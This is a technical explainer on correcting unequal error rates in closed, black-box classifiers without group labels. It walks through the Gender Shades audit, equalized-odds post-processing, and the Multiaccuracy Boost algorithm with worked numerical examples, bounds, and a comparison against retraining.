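# Bias correction for black-box classifiers without access to sensitive attributes: what can and cannot be achieved

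## Unequal errors, closed models and missing group labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into "will repay" or "will default". Bias correction means adjusting the program or its predictions when it makes many more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Most methods assume that whoever is correcting the model can retrain it and knows each person's sensitive attribute, the characteristic, such as race or gender, that defines the groups being compared. A company that rents a classifier over the internet often has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot retrain the model. It may also lack group labels, the records of each person's sensitive attribute, because privacy law often restricts collecting them.

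The standard example of unequal errors is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. It used names, titles and appearance to label each person as male or female, the same two categories the services used.

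Share of faces misclassified, in per cent:

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The vendors could truthfully have advertised overall accuracies of 88% to 94% on these portraits. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so a classifier can do very badly on a small group without changing it much. Darker women made up 21.3% of the faces and at least 61% of each service's errors. Their errors would have affected overall accuracy much less on the older test sets. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker women were 4.4% of the people, while lighter men were 59.4%. If IBM's error rates for each group, including darker women, had stayed the same on that mix of faces, its overall error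 would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

Poor photographs could also have explained the unequal errors, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of comparable resolution. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this subset, but none of the men or lighter women.

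These numbers are now out of date. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 showed that the named vendors had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, gave the same task to four general-purpose models. On one set of faces, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men, a difference of six faces with 120 in each group, and Google's smaller Gemma 3n did slightly better on women. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal was right 95.4% of the time on that set but only 48.8% on another, which is no better than chance. Error rates depend on both the model and the population, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

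### Counting errors by group

To illustrate the measures, suppose a classifier flags patients who may have a disease, and 1,000 patients fall into two groups.

| Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 20 | 20 | 380 | 800 |
| B | 64 | 36 | 16 | 84 | 200 |

The *error rate* is the share of people the classifier misclassifies. It is 9.2% overall, but 5% in group A (40 of 800) and 26% in group B (52 of 200). The *error gap* is the difference between the two groups' error rates, here 21 percentage points. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 74% in group B.

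An error rate combines two kinds of mistake. The *false negative rate*, the share of ill people whom the classifier misses, is 5% in A and 36% in B. The *false positive rate*, the share of healthy people whom it flags, is 5% in A and 16% in B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that both rates should be the same in every group, a condition they named *equalized odds*. If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the prediction and G the group, equalized odds requires that Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) not depend on g, for y = 0 and for y = 1. (A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires this only for y = 1, where 1 is the outcome people want, such as repaying a loan.) The patient classifier above violates equalized odds, and so did the gender services. With skin type as the group and "female" as the positive outcome, Microsoft's false negative rate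 was 20.8% for darker faces and 1.7% for lighter ones.

Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a threshold. The scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the people who receive 0.8 turn out to be ill. Calibration is reasonable to want, but it is compatible with a large error gap. Suppose that in group A everyone flagged has a score of 0.95 and everyone cleared has 0.05, while in group B the two scores are 0.80 and 0.30. In B, 64 of the 80 people flagged are ill (80%), as are 36 of the 120 cleared (30%). The scores are exactly calibrated in both groups, yet the gap is still 21 points because the classifier has less predictive information about people in group B. Hardt and colleagues cite a general result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalized odds.

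### What the corrector can see of the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into grades borrowed from software security testing. Black-box access allows someone to choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind an answer or the embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input). White-box access gives a full view, including the weights, and allows the holder to retrain the model. Each grade includes the one below it. For example, anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

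Writers agree less on how to classify access to a model's scores. Casper and colleagues count a model's probabilities as grey-box information, and so does *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). But Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call their correction method black-box, although they define it for a model that returns a number between 0 and 1. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since a score that the vendor returns with every answer is an output like any other.

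The form of the vendor's output does matter, though. In the 2018 audit, Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, "female" or "male", while IBM also returned a confidence score. With only labels, customers cannot distinguish borderline errors from confident ones or change the decision threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that the vendors had already chosen a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and that users had no way to choose another.

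A corrector with black-box access can still use embeddings, because it can get them from a separate model. Kim and colleagues ran their face images through a separately trained encoder and treated the classifier as a black box. The corrector can therefore use a rich description of each input without any information about how the classifier computes its score.

### Where the group labels are missing

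"Without group labels" is ambiguous because labels can be missing when the vendor trains the original model, or when someone later fits a correction, tunes it by choosing among candidate versions, evaluates the result, or applies the corrected model to a new person. Methods that do without labels at one of these stages often need them at another.

Methods that train without group labels most often use them during tuning. Researchers usually withhold the labels during training, then use them to decide which version of the model to keep. *ProME* (2026) does this openly, with group labels available in the validation set but not in the training data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reviews competing methods and concludes that all of them, including those designed to train without group information, rely on it for the final selection. *Change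 is Hard* (2023) cites a drop of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy when researchers select on average accuracy instead. A company with no group labels should expect results closer to that lower level.

The word "blind" can be similarly misleading. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) has an "attribute-blind" mode, in which the corrected classifier uses a prediction of the person's group instead of the group itself. Training that predictor still requires group labels. In most of the experiments, supplying the true group gave fairer results.

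A model can use group membership even without a group label, because other features can carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encoding. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of US neighbourhoods, which correlate so strongly with race that a model can discriminate by address alone. Deleting the race column leaves this bias in place and removes the data needed to measure it.

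### Helping the worst-served group or equalising errors

Bias correction also requires choosing a goal, such as lowering the error of the worst-off group or making the groups' errors equal. A correction can achieve the first while making the second worse. Suppose it lowers group B's error in the example from 26% to 22%, and group A's from 5% to zero. Worst-group accuracy has risen by four points and both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 21 points to 22.

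In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) survey methods for data with missing group labels. They find that some experiments targeting the worst-off group also improved measures such as equalized odds, while others did not. Kim and colleagues explicitly aim for higher accuracy across many subgroups, which they distinguish from parity between groups. Their method should be judged mainly on its errors for the worst-served groups, and any narrowing of the gap between groups needs to be checked separately.

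### Why a separate threshold for each group is ruled out

Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model, so it is the natural approach when the model is closed. It is also less developed than methods that change the training procedure. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 341 bias-mitigation methods, of which over 200 changed the training procedure and only 56 were post-processing.

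The classic post-processing method, from Hardt and colleagues, takes a classifier's score and sets a different threshold for each group. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group. The method lowers the threshold for the group whose deserving members the classifier misses more often, until the true positive rates match. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must also match, and there may be no pair of thresholds that achieves both. In that case, the method picks one of two thresholds at random for each person, with set probabilities.

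It works even when the model returns only labels. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) sets out this version as a small linear program with four unknowns, one for each combination of group and original prediction. Each unknown is the probability that the corrected classifier gives such a person a positive answer, and the program finds the four values that satisfy equalized odds with the fewest errors. For the patients above, the solution leaves group B's predictions unchanged. In group A, it keeps the flag for a random two thirds of the people the classifier flagged and adds one for a random 13% or so of those it cleared. Both groups then have B's original error rates, with 36% of the ill missed and 16% of the healthy flagged, for an overall error rate of 26%. This is levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by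 making the better-served group worse off. A finer score would allow more options than two labels do, but Hardt and colleagues note that the worst-served group still limits what an equalized-odds classifier can achieve.

This method needs only the model's predictions, not its weights, embeddings or even input features. But it needs group labels both to fit the correction and to apply it. Fitting the thresholds or probabilities requires data that includes prediction, outcome and group together, because the rates to be matched are rates within groups. Applying them requires the group of every new person, because the threshold depends on the group. Awasthi and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, the method can tolerate a fair amount of error in the group labels used for fitting, but they still assume the true group is available at the moment of prediction.

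Ţifrea and colleagues remove the need to know a person's group when the corrected model is in use. Instead of a rule for each group, they fit a single correction term, T, that depends on the person's ordinary features: f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x), where f_base is the original model. Fitting T still requires a sample with group labels, because the method penalises unfairness between groups and that penalty can't be computed without them.

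### The setting without any group labels

Kim and colleagues posed the remaining problem, in which the model f₀ is closed. The corrector can submit any input x and read the score f₀(x), between 0 and 1, without knowing how the vendor trained the model. The corrector also holds an *audit set*, a fairly small sample of pairs (x, y) in which y is the *outcome label*, the correct answer for that person. Neither the audit set nor any later input carries a group label. The corrector must use f₀ and the audit set to build a new classifier that takes only x as input and calls f₀ where needed. In two of their experiments, the audit sets held 855 faces and 3,017 survey respondents, while the original models were trained on more than 200,000 images and 27,145 people. The guarantees are relative to the population the audit set comes from, so a group that hardly appears in that population gets little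 protection.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues repeat the gender classification task, so the outcome label is the person's gender. Their algorithm does not take gender as an input, but it learns from the model's mistakes, and identifying those mistakes requires the true gender of everyone in the audit set. Only race or skin type is actually hidden. Their income-prediction experiment is the cleaner test because they removed both race and gender from the data.

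In all of this work, researchers hide group labels from the correction algorithm and then use them to evaluate it, since error rates by group cannot be calculated without them. Kim and colleagues say they could report the disparities only because their test data recorded gender and race. They could not report error rates by race for CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs on which they trained their starting model, because it had no race labels. A company with no group labels for its customers is in the same position. It could run the correction but would have no direct way to tell whether the gap in error rates between groups had closed.

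## How a blind auditor finds and corrects errors

A corrector without group labels can check whether the people the model gets wrong have visible features in common, although it cannot compare one group's errors with another's. If scores run too low for people with some combination of features, a simple learning algorithm can detect the pattern, and the corrector can then raise those people's scores without anyone having named a group. Kim and colleagues call the learning algorithm an *auditor* and the whole procedure Multiaccuracy Boost. The procedure alternates between searching for a pattern in the errors and correcting it, and stops when the search finds no pattern large enough to matter.

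Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the underlying idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They wanted accurate predictions for every group that a simple rule can pick out, not just a short list of familiar ones. They focused on multicalibration, which requires calibrated scores within every such group. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition and needs less data.

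### Testing for bias without naming a group

The auditor works on *residuals*. A person's residual is f(x) − y(x), the model's score minus the outcome label. An ill patient (y = 1) with a score of 0.2 has a residual of −0.8, and a healthy patient with the same score has a residual of 0.2. A *test* c is a function that gives each input a number between −1 and 1, and C is a chosen class of tests. A model f is (C, α)-multiaccurate if

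E[c(x)(f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every c in C,

where E is the average over the population the audit set comes from and α is a small tolerance. The simplest kind of test equals 1 for members of some set S and 0 for everyone else. The inequality then limits how far scores in S can run too high. The negated test, which equals −1 on S, limits how far they can run too low, so C normally contains both. (In the version they published in 2019, Kim and colleagues put an absolute value around the average, which has the same effect.)

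The average covers the whole population, not just S, so the condition is looser for smaller groups. If S is a share γ of the population, the average residual within S can be as large as α/γ. With α = 0.02, scores can be off by 0.04 on average in a group that is half the population and by 0.2 in a group that is a tenth of it. For a group that is a fiftieth of the population, the limit is 1, so the condition allows any error, because a residual can never exceed 1.

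Ideally C would contain every possible test, but it has to be *learnable*, which means simple enough that a pattern found in the sample will usually hold in the population. If C contained every test, one of them would equal 1 wherever the score is too high and −1 wherever it is too low. A model can pass that test only if its scores are within α of the correct answers on average. This would require knowing almost everyone's outcome, and a small sample doesn't contain that information. C would also contain a function that matches the residuals of 855 audited people exactly but is useless for anyone else.

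Kim and colleagues give decision trees of depth four as an example. Such a tree sorts people by at most four questions, so it can isolate a group defined by race, gender and two other features, provided race and gender are in the data. When they are missing, the tree has to use features correlated with them instead.

For a finite class, the sample needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that about 8,500 people are enough to estimate 1,000 tests to within 0.05, with 95% confidence in all of them at once. A million tests would need about 14,000 people. The sample grows much faster with precision, quadrupling when the tolerance is halved. With 855 people, the size of the smallest audit set Kim and colleagues used, the same inequality guarantees 1,000 estimates only to within about 0.16.

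### One round of the algorithm

The corrector begins by submitting everyone in the audit set to the original model f₀ and recording the scores. The scores divide people into X₀, those with 1/2 or less, and X₁, those above 1/2. This division follows the model's initial decision and never changes afterwards. Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute the residuals of the current model, f_t.
2. Fit the auditor three times, to everyone's residuals, to those in X₀ and to those in X₁. Each fit produces a function h that estimates the residual from a person's features.
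3. For each h, compute the average of h(x)(f_t(x) − y(x)), and keep the largest of the three.
4. If the largest is at most α, stop and return f_t.
5. Otherwise, lower the scores in that set where h is positive, raise them where h is negative, and go back to step 1.

The division into X₀ and X₁ matters because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. In the earlier patient example, the classifier flagged 80 people in group B, of whom 16 were healthy, and cleared 120, of whom 36 were ill. If the scores are 1 for flagged patients and 0 for cleared ones, the average residual is +0.2 among those flagged and −0.3 among those cleared, but only −0.1 across the whole group. The two kinds of mistake may also have different causes, and a simple auditor has a better chance of finding each one separately.

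Step 5 multiplies the odds of the score, q = f/(1 − f), by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size, and then converts the result back to a score using f = q/(1 + q), as the proof in the appendix shows. The algorithm box writes this update as f_{t+1}(x) ∝ e^(−ηh(x)) · f_t(x), which is easy to misread as multiplying the score itself. Doing that could push the score above 1.

Suppose the audit set has 1,000 people and the auditor is a decision tree. When fitted to X₀, the tree finds 120 people whose scores are 0.4 too low on average, so h is −0.4 for them and 0 for everyone else. The average in step 3 is 0.12 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0192. This exceeds α = 0.01, so it counts as a violation and the corrector updates the scores. If η = 1, the update multiplies the odds for each of the 120 people by e^0.4, or about 1.49.

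| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.639 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | 0.818 | 1.221 | 0.55 |

Only the third person's decision changes. A very low score barely changes, and reversing a confident prediction would take many rounds of evidence in the same direction. A score of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, because its odds are zero or infinite, so a customer of a service that returns only labels would first have to replace the labels with less extreme scores, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

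The violation in this example, 0.0192, looks small next to a bias of 0.4 partly because h is small. A test equal to −1 on the same 120 people would have given 0.048. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) analyse a general family of such algorithms that includes Multiaccuracy Boost, and divide the violation by the root mean square of h. This gives 0.139 for either test, so the stopping rule no longer depends on how the auditor scales its output.

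Kim and colleagues used two kinds of auditor, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and shallow decision trees. The values of h also help a person see where a model fails. When they audited a gender classifier on the Gender Shades portraits, the first auditor made its largest corrections for women, and the second for darker-skinned women. Men in suits received almost no correction.

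Stopping proves only that this auditor found nothing above α. To conclude that the model is multiaccurate for all of C, the auditor must find a test about as good as the best one in C, and for some classes that search is computationally hard. According to Ye and Li, if the auditor always finds at least a fraction κ of the strongest correlation available, the remaining violation can be up to 2α/κ in their normalised units, or 4α when κ = 1/2. In their simulations, an auditor that could only shift everyone in a given score range by the same amount achieved little without an explicit split by group. Linear and tree auditors reduced both subgroup bias and overall prediction error much more, although they could still use the group columns as features.

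### A group the auditor can only partly detect

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people belong to a hidden group whose scores are 0.3 too low. The other 900 people's scores are right on average. A visible feature marks 80 people in the hidden group and 90 of the others.

Among the 170 people with the feature, the average residual is 80 × (−0.3) / 170, or about −0.141. Without group labels, the corrector adds 0.141 to all 170 scores. This example uses a constant to keep the arithmetic simple, whereas Multiaccuracy Boost would multiply the odds, which changes scores near 1/2 more than extreme ones. The scores of the 80 group members with the feature are now 0.159 too low, and those of the 20 without it are still 0.3 too low. The group's average bias has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.187. The 90 people outside the group who have the feature now have scores that are 0.141 too high, an average bias of about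 0.014 across all 900 people outside the group.

Now suppose the feature marks the same number of people but is unrelated to group membership, so it picks out 17% of each group, or 17 people from one and 153 from the other. Their average residual is −0.03, the same as in the whole population, and the correction achieves almost nothing.

| | Average residual, hidden group | Average residual, everyone else |
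|---|---|---|
| Before correction | −0.300 | 0.000 |
| Feature marks 80 of 100 and 90 of 900 | −0.187 | +0.014 |
| Feature marks 17 of 100 and 153 of 900 | −0.295 | +0.005 |

More rounds don't help much. With the informative feature, the auditor can next notice that the 830 unmarked people have scores about 0.007 too low. After that correction, the hidden group's scores are 0.186 too low and everyone else's are 0.021 too high, and no test based on the feature can detect the remaining error. With the unrelated feature, everybody's score ends up raised by 0.03. The hidden group's scores are then 0.27 too low and everyone else's are 0.03 too high, so the audit passes even though the two groups are as far apart as at the start.

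Suppose a group's scores are all too low by the same amount, everyone else's are right on average, and the corrector removes all the bias it can detect. The fraction of the group's bias that remains is then 1 minus the average, over the group's members, of the probability of membership given the visible features. In the first case, a marked person has a 47% chance of belonging to the group and an unmarked person a 2.4% chance. The average over the 100 members is 38%, so 62% of the bias remains. Even if most members of a small group have a feature, it can be a poor guide to membership if many other people share it.

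The tolerance, α, also has to be smaller than the violation to be corrected. In the first case, a test equal to −1 for everyone with the feature has a violation of 24/1,000, or 0.024, so a corrector who had set α = 0.05 would have stopped before making any change.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result when the visible stand-in is a guess at each person's group. Correcting the model on the guessed groups significantly reduces violations for the true groups, and the guesses also provide an upper bound on those violations.

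### From unbiased scores to correct decisions

Multiaccuracy constrains average scores, but the people affected care about decisions. Proposition 1 in Kim and colleagues' paper shows that multiaccuracy can also limit classification errors within a group. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. The ideal test for S equals +1 for members whose outcome is 0, −1 for members whose outcome is 1, and 0 for everyone outside S. If C contains a test whose average distance from this ideal is at most τ, any (C, α)-multiaccurate model misclassifies at most a fraction 2(α + τ)/γ of S.

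Multiplying each residual by the ideal test's value gives its absolute value, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. Anyone the model misclassifies has an absolute residual of at least 1/2. If the sum of the absolute residuals in S, divided by the size of the whole population, is at most α + τ, then misclassified members of S make up at most 2(α + τ) of the population.

Suppose some rule in C is correct for all but a fraction e of S and gives 0 outside S. Then τ = 2eγ, and the bound becomes 4e + 2α/γ. If the rule has a 5% error rate on S, the first term is 20%. If S is a tenth of the population and α = 0.02, the second term adds 40 percentage points. If even the best rule in C is wrong for a quarter of S, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

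That limit is not an artefact of the proof. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, call multiaccuracy "rather weak" on its own. They measure a test by its correlation with the outcomes, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss, so a rule that is wrong a quarter of the time has correlation 1/2. When some test in C has correlation a above 1/2, a perfectly multiaccurate model has correlation at least 2a − 1. At 1/2 they construct a perfectly multiaccurate model whose scores carry no information about the outcomes. A miniature version needs only four equally common types of people:

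| Type | True outcome | Model's prediction | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right half the time and the simple rule three quarters of the time. The model's residuals for types 1 to 4 are 0, −1, +1 and 0. They cancel over the whole population, and also when weighted by the simple rule, which makes the same prediction for types 2 and 3. If those are the only tests in C, the model passes with α = 0.

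Casacuberta and colleagues show that requiring calibration over the whole population as well fully fixes this problem, because the model's decisions then correlate with the outcomes at least as well as the best test in C. The model in the table isn't calibrated, since only half of the people with a score of 1 have the outcome 1. Multiaccuracy Boost would also detect the errors, because it audits X₁ separately and half the scores there are far too high. The algorithm is therefore somewhat stronger than the definition of multiaccuracy requires.

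Even so, it can leave a large error gap unchanged. In the calibrated version of the patient example, the average residual is zero among both the flagged and the cleared people in each group. An auditor that checked only these four subsets would find nothing to correct, even with the group labels, and the gap would stay at 21 points. Only features that separate the ill from the healthy within group B could reduce the gap.

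### How many rounds, and how much data

Theorem 2 shows that the process ends. The proof tracks the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With a step size of η = α/4, each update lowers the loss by at least α²/16. Since the loss can't fall below zero, there can be at most 16ℓ/α² updates, where ℓ is the loss of the original model. The theorem states this as O(ℓ/α²) rounds, which it calls T. If every round uses fresh data, the total number of labelled examples is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

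T · (d(C) + log(1/δ)) / α²,

where δ is the probability of failure and d(C) measures the complexity of the class. For a finite class, d(C) is the logarithm of the number of tests.

These worst-case figures are very large. With ℓ = 0.3 and α = 0.02, just small enough to detect the informative feature above, the proof allows up to 12,000 rounds. It also requires each average to be accurate to within α/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 850,000 people per round for 1,000 tests, or around ten billion in all. In the income experiment, Kim and colleagues' algorithm stopped after 50 rounds with 3,017 people. They used a step size of 1, and they note that someone with little data can reuse a single batch in every round, adding noise to limit overfitting.

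Later work has narrowed the gap between theory and practice. Ye and Li show that when every round reuses the same data, the required sample no longer has to be multiplied by the number of rounds. For squared-error loss, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) also gives a sample size of order 1/α² for multiaccuracy, where Theorem 2 implies 1/α⁴. The current benchmark is the bound in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026). For n tests, the multiaccuracy part of this bound is of order log(n)/α², and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. With 1,000 tests and α = 0.02, that is some constant times 17,000. Requiring calibration over the whole population as well adds a term of about 1/α^(5/2), but only if the model may answer partly at random. A model that must always give the same person the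 same score can need more data.

Kim and colleagues also propose a faster auditor, which they used in their face experiments. It fits the slope of the loss with respect to the score, 1/(1 − f(x) − y(x)), instead of the residual. For a person with y = 1, a score of 0.5 gives a slope of −2 and a score of 0.05 gives −20, while the residuals are −0.5 and −0.95. Confident mistakes therefore get much more weight. Kim and colleagues smooth values beyond 10 so that a few outliers don't dominate. Under Proposition 4, the number of rounds grows with log(1/α). But the auditor returns zero, which ends the process, whenever it can't fit the slope well enough, so a quick finish doesn't necessarily mean that the errors have been corrected.

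An expressive auditor that runs too long on a small audit set starts fitting noise. In Ye and Li's simulations, the best stopping point came later with larger samples, and cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from fitting, chose it fairly reliably. They also found that dividing the data into more groups and score ranges improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall error.

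### How much harm "do no harm" allows

Correcting one group's scores can damage another's, as happened to the 90 people above who merely shared a feature with the hidden group. Theorem 3, which Kim and colleagues call the do-no-harm guarantee, limits the damage. (The 2019 version numbers it Theorem 2 and the convergence result Theorem 3.) Let S be a group with at least a share γ of the population, and suppose the auditor checks the test for S and its negation. If α ≤ βγ, then

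error of the final model on S ≤ 3 × (error of f₀ on S) + 4β.

The proof depends on the division into X₀ and X₁. If f₀ was nearly always right about the members of S it classified as positive, their average outcome is close to 1, and a model that passes the audit must keep their average score close to 1 too. Each true positive that the correction wrongly flips to negative lowers that average score, because the person's score is now 1/2 or less. The rate of these wrong flips is therefore at most twice the initial error plus a term for the tolerance. Adding the initial errors gives the factor of 3. The same reasoning covers the people f₀ classified as negative.

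This guarantee is very weak for a group that the model already serves well. The smallest β the theorem permits is α/γ. For a tenth of the population with an initial error of 5%, α = 0.02 gives β = 0.2 and a bound of 15% + 80% = 95%. Lowering the bound to 20% would require α = 0.00125, and with an initial loss of 0.3 the convergence proof would then allow about three million rounds. Even with perfect auditing, the bound is three times the initial error. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and don't expect errors to increase in practice, since every update lowers the average loss. But in one of their face experiments, the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%.

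A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only groups the auditor can identify. If race is missing from the data and no combination of features reproduces it, the guarantee does not cover racial groups. It also does not cover the 90 people in the example, because identifying them would require knowing who is not in the hidden group.

### How it differs from gradient boosting

The procedure resembles gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by fitting one small model after another, usually a decision tree, to the errors of the sum of the models so far. The derivative of cross-entropy loss with respect to the log-odds is the residual f(x) − y(x). A round of Multiaccuracy Boost that fits a tree to everyone's residuals and subtracts η times the tree's output from the log-odds is therefore an ordinary gradient boosting step.

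Kim and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to standard boosting but point to differences. Standard boosting usually starts from a constant and has enough data to learn the whole task. Multiaccuracy Boost starts from f₀, a model someone else trained on far more data, and the audit set only has to show where f₀ is wrong. Learning a simple pattern of errors takes much less data than learning to recognise faces. The algorithm also audits X₀ and X₁ separately, which the do-no-harm proof requires, and its stopping rule guarantees that the auditor finds no violation above α.

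Multiaccuracy Boost is not the only way to obtain this certificate. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* points out that minimising squared or logistic loss over weighted sums of the tests in C also produces a multiaccurate model, because no test correlates with the residuals at the minimum. Ordinary gradient boosting can do this minimisation, so someone with a standard boosting library that accepts starting scores could reproduce most of Multiaccuracy Boost by supplying f₀'s log-odds as those scores and checking the violations at the end.

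The vendor of f₀ presumably minimised a loss too, but f₀ isn't already multiaccurate, partly because the vendor used a different population and partly because the property holds only for the tests the training procedure effectively covered. In Ye and Li's simulation, a linear model with the group columns among its inputs had little systematic bias by group, and leaving those columns out made the bias larger. A random forest was often more accurate overall but could still be more biased against particular groups. Kim and colleagues' method makes no assumption about how f₀ was built. In principle, it applies even if the vendor deliberately builds in errors for one group while keeping the averages respectable, as long as those errors follow a pattern the auditor can learn.

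### What the corrected model needs for each new person

Because every update adds something to the log-odds, the finished model is the original plus a sum of corrections:

log-odds of f_T(x) = log-odds of f₀(x) − η × (the sum of h_t(x) over the rounds that updated x's set).

To score a new person, the corrector needs:

- the vendor's score f₀(x), from one query, which also determines whether the person falls in X₀ or X₁;
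- the features the auditor used, along with any separate encoder that produces them;
- the saved functions h_t, the step size, and a record of which set each round updated.

This stage does not use the outcome label, the group label or the vendor's weights. In the face experiments, the algorithm stopped after five rounds on one dataset and seven on another, so the correction is a handful of linear functions. The encoder is the heavier component. Kim and colleagues' released code requires Facenet, a face recognition library, and the general-purpose packages scikit-learn and TensorFlow.

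The corrector still depends on the vendor for every prediction, and the saved corrections are fitted to the errors of one version of f₀. If the vendor updates the model, as the companies in the Gender Shades audit did, some of those errors may disappear, and the old corrections would then make accurate scores less accurate. The corrector would have to query the new model on the audit set and fit the corrections again.

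## Black-box correction against retraining the last two layers

A company that had the vendor's weights could use the audit set to retrain the network's last layers, which changes the model itself instead of correcting its scores. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2018, in the paper that introduced Multiaccuracy Boost. Their experiment is the original evidence that someone without the weights or group labels can correct a model about as well as someone who has the weights. The network and photographs are old, so the error rates don't show what either approach achieves today.

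Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to classify gender on CelebA, where it was 98.4% accurate. They then treated it as a black box and corrected it on two other datasets. LFW+a is a version of the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs with labels for gender and race; they used 6,263 images for the audit and 6,880 for testing. PPB is the set of parliamentary portraits from the Gender Shades study; they used 855 for the audit and 415 for testing. The auditor was a ridge regression that was not given anyone's race or skin type.

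On LFW+a, the error rate for Black women fell from 20.4% to 8.2% with the black-box correction, and to 11.6% when Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers on the same audit data. On PPB, the error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5% with the correction and to 6.8% with retraining. The paper gives only percentages, but the groups are so small that only certain whole numbers of people could produce them. The table below converts the percentages to counts and adds results from another draft of the paper, in which Kim and colleagues retrained only the last layer.

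People misclassified (figures for LFW+a men are approximate):

| Test group | Size | Original model | Black-box correction | Last layer retrained | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, Black women | 147 | 30 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| LFW+a, men | 5,400 | 40 | 170 | 110 | 100 |
| PPB, darker women | 88 | 35 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| PPB, lighter women | 97 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PPB, men | 230 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

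### A difference of five people

Retraining the last two layers led to five more darker-skinned women being classified correctly on PPB than the black-box correction did, but five fewer Black women on LFW+a. Neither difference is large enough to show which method is better for these groups.

Both methods classified the same people, so the comparison depends on the people whom only one method classified correctly. Kim and colleagues don't report how far the errors overlapped. On PPB, the best case for retraining is that all six of its errors were also among the black-box method's eleven. The methods would then differ on five women, and retraining would have classified all five correctly. If the methods were equally accurate, all five differences would favour the same method one time in 16, so the p-value is 0.06 even in this case. If the errors didn't overlap at all, it is 0.33. Over all 415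 people, retraining made 9 errors and the black-box method 16, which gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.23 depending on the overlap. These results are only weak evidence that retraining is more accurate.

The improvement over the original model is much clearer. The drop from 35 errors to 11 has a p-value below 0.001 even on the least favourable assumption about overlap. The remaining error rate is uncertain, though. The corrected model made 11 errors among 88 women, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 21% for its error rate. For retraining, the interval is about 3% to 14%.

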